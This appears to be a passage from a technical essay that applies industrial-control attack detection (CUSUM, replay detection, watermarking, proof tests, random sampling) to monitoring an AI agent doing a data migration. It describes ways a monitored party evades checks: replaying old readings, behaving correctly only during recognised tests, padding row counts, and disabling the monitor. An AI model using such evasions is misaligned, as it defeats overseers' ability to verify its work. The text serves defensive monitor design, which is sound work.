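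Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, used this kind of calculation to compare detectors. They assumed that the attacker knows the model, the test and the threshold. Such an attacker never causes an alarm, so every detector has a detection rate of zero and the usual measures of accuracy can't distinguish between them. They instead compared how much damage per minute an undetected attack could do under each detector, with all detectors set to the same average time between false alarms.

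They found that tests that accumulate evidence, such as CUSUM, limited the damage better than thresholds on single residuals, which most of the earlier work they reviewed had used. In one experiment at a room-sized water treatment plant, the attacker made the level in a tank appear lower than it was. The tank would overflow if the true level rose 0.3 metres above the reported one. A CUSUM with about 170 minutes between false alarms kept the gap below 0.3 metres in undetected attacks, but a threshold on single residuals did so only at settings that caused many false alarms.

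A better model of the process also limits what an attacker can do without being detected. In another experiment at the plant, the attacker falsified an acidity sensor so that a pump would add too much acid. An undetected attack took more than five minutes to bring the pH below 5, where the water could damage the plant's membranes, when the detector used the best model, but less than three minutes when it used a simpler linear model. Data from a working water utility showed a similar benefit from predicting one signal partly from another that normally moves with it, as long as the attacker controlled only one of them.

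Attacks on actuators, the devices that carry out a controller's commands, were harder to hide than attacks on sensors. An attacker who falsifies a sensor chooses the reading directly, but the effect of a false action also depends on everything else that happens in the system. In a simulated power grid, a controller that responded to accumulated error eventually cancelled the effect of a compromised actuator, although the temporary deviation could be large. It could not remove the lasting effect of a false sensor reading.

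These results limit only the rate of damage, so the total still grows with the length of the job. Over 10,000 batches, an allowance of 2.5 records per batch permits a loss of 25,000. Periodic exact checks limit the total. If the harness compares record identifiers every 20 batches and resends whatever is missing, at most about 130 records (80 + 2.5 × 20) can go missing between comparisons without an alarm.

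### Replayed readings and random test signals

In a *replay attack*, the attacker records a sensor's readings during normal operation and plays them back while disrupting the system. In a seminar on *Secure Control Against Replay Attacks*, Sinopoli compares this to intruders replaying recorded security video. The attacker needs no model of the system, because the recording already looks normal.

An observer that compares readings with its predictions may not detect that recorded readings have replaced live ones. *Physical Watermarking for Replay Attack Detection in Continuous-time Systems* (2021) distinguishes two cases. If the difference between the observer's current estimate and its estimate at the time of the recording shrinks toward zero, the prediction errors (innovations) soon look normal again and the detector misses the replay. If the difference grows, a long enough replay triggers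 an alarm.

Engineers can expose a replay in the first case by adding a small random signal, called a *physical watermark*, to the system's inputs. Replayed readings contain the response to an old signal instead of the current one. *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design* (2019) describes the test as checking whether the system responds to the signal as its model predicts.

In the migration, the harness could randomly send 80 or 120 records per batch instead of always 100. The residual is then the number sent minus the second sensor's reading, and its variance is still 100 when the readings are true. If the sensor replays the reading from an old batch, the residual also includes the difference between the current and old batch sizes. Each size has a variance of 400, so the variance of the residual rises to 400 + 400 + 100, or 900.

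| Variation in batch size | Variance of the residual under replay, relative to normal | Replayed batches with a residual beyond ±30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.3% |
| ±5 | 1.5 | 1.3% |
| ±20 | 9 | 42% |

Without variation, the replayed readings look exactly like true ones. With a variation of ±20, a threshold of 30 in either direction would expose the replay after two or three batches on average. The same test would also catch an accidental replay, such as a cached status page.

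Varying the batch size does little harm to a software agent's work, but in a physical plant the random signal moves the process away from its best setting. Mo, Chabukswar and Sinopoli (2014), in *Detecting Integrity Attacks on SCADA Systems*, therefore choose the signal that gives the best chance of detection for a given loss of control performance. *On the invariance of risk-sensitive LQR gain under input randomization* (2026) explains that the random signal does not change the controller's best gain in common designs that minimise average squared error. Engineers can therefore choose the signal's size separately from the gain in these designs.

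The watermark has to stay secret. If an attacker who controls a sensor knows the control rule, they can calculate each input and report the readings a healthy system would have produced. *Dynamic Watermarking* (2016) describes random inputs that only the actuator knows. The attacker cannot separate these inputs from ordinary process noise, but risks exposure if the reported readings don't correlate with them.

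This protection weakens if the attacker can see the inputs as they happen. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues show in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems* that passive monitoring can fail against an attacker who knows the model and has access to some of the inputs and outputs. *Detecting integrity attacks on control systems* reports that early watermark designs assumed the attacker would not use live access to build convincing false readings. It proposes a more robust watermark for an attacker who can see only some of the inputs and outputs.

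In the migration, an agent that sends the batches itself already has their sizes, so a watermark is mainly useful against old or cached readings from elsewhere.

### Proof tests

Some sensors, such as the high-level alarm at Texas City, are meant to stay silent for years, so a broken one looks the same as a working one. In a *proof test*, technicians create the condition the sensor should detect, for example by raising the liquid in a test chamber to the alarm level, and check that the alarm sounds.

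The interval between tests determines how long a failure can stay hidden. If failures are equally likely at any time, one goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. A sensor that fails at a rate λ and is tested at intervals of T therefore provides no protection for about λT/2 of the time. A sensor that fails once in 50 years is out of action about 1% of the time with yearly tests and about 5% with tests every five years.

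In the migration, the harness could hold back 50 records from a batch and report it as a full batch of 100. The second sensor should then show about 50 new rows, and the residual should be about 50. A threshold of 30 would raise an alarm in about 98% of such tests. If several tests raise no alarm, something between the target table and the alarm is broken. The harness would then send the 50 records and leave the test out of its running totals.

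Unlike the test record described earlier, a proof test also tests the alarm. However, it is evidence about normal service only if the sensor behaves the same way there as it does during the test. An attacker who can recognise a test can let the sensor work correctly until the test is over. Unannounced tests at random times make this harder if the test batches look like ordinary ones.

### Random inspection after the claim

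The harness can also wait until the agent claims to have finished, then choose some records at random and look for each one in the target. Suppose it checks 100 of the 10,000 records when 300 are missing. The chance that all 100 are present is about 0.97^100, or 5%, so the check has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing record.

False totals do not affect this calculation, because the harness examines individual records instead of a count. In the power-grid notation, each inspected record adds a row to H after the attacker has chosen the falsification, so consistent errors in the old readings do not make the new reading agree with them.

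The order matters because an agent or attacker who knew the 100 records in advance could make those correct and leave errors in the other 9,900. For the same reason, the harness should draw the sample itself instead of asking the agent for examples.

Detecting rare errors requires much larger samples. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one missing record, the harness would have to check about 290 records if 100 were missing, about 2,590 if 10 were missing, and 9,500 if only one was. A clean sample of 100 therefore supports the claim that most records arrived, but not that all did. If the sample does contain a missing record, the harness still needs a full comparison to find any others.

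As with any read-back, each inspection should also compare the contents of the record with the source.

### A reading path the agent cannot write to

All of these tests depend on evidence that the attacker cannot alter. Random inspection fails if the attacker can supply the answer to each query as it arrives. A proof test fails if the attacker can write the expected alarm into the log. The tolerance counts assume that at least some sensors are uncompromised, and the limits on hidden damage assume that the comparison itself is sound. In the extreme case described by Urbina and colleagues, an attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can keep the residual at zero while driving the system into any state.

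The harness needs at least one measurement of the world state that the agent cannot alter before it reaches the stop rule. The harness can query the world state under its own read-only account, draw its random samples outside the agent's context, and store the results where the agent has no permission to change them. The agent should also be unable to change the alarm limit or turn the monitor off.

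A detector can also miss a fault if the agent can change the data the detector reads. In the migration, the agent needs permission to write to the target table, so it could add rows that make the count correct without moving the missing records. A read-only query would report those rows accurately but would not show that the original records are missing. To find the error, the harness has to compare the target with a copy of the source that the agent cannot change.

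Separate permissions protect the monitor from honest mistakes as well as attacks. For example, an agent might misread a routine instruction as permission to turn the monitor off.
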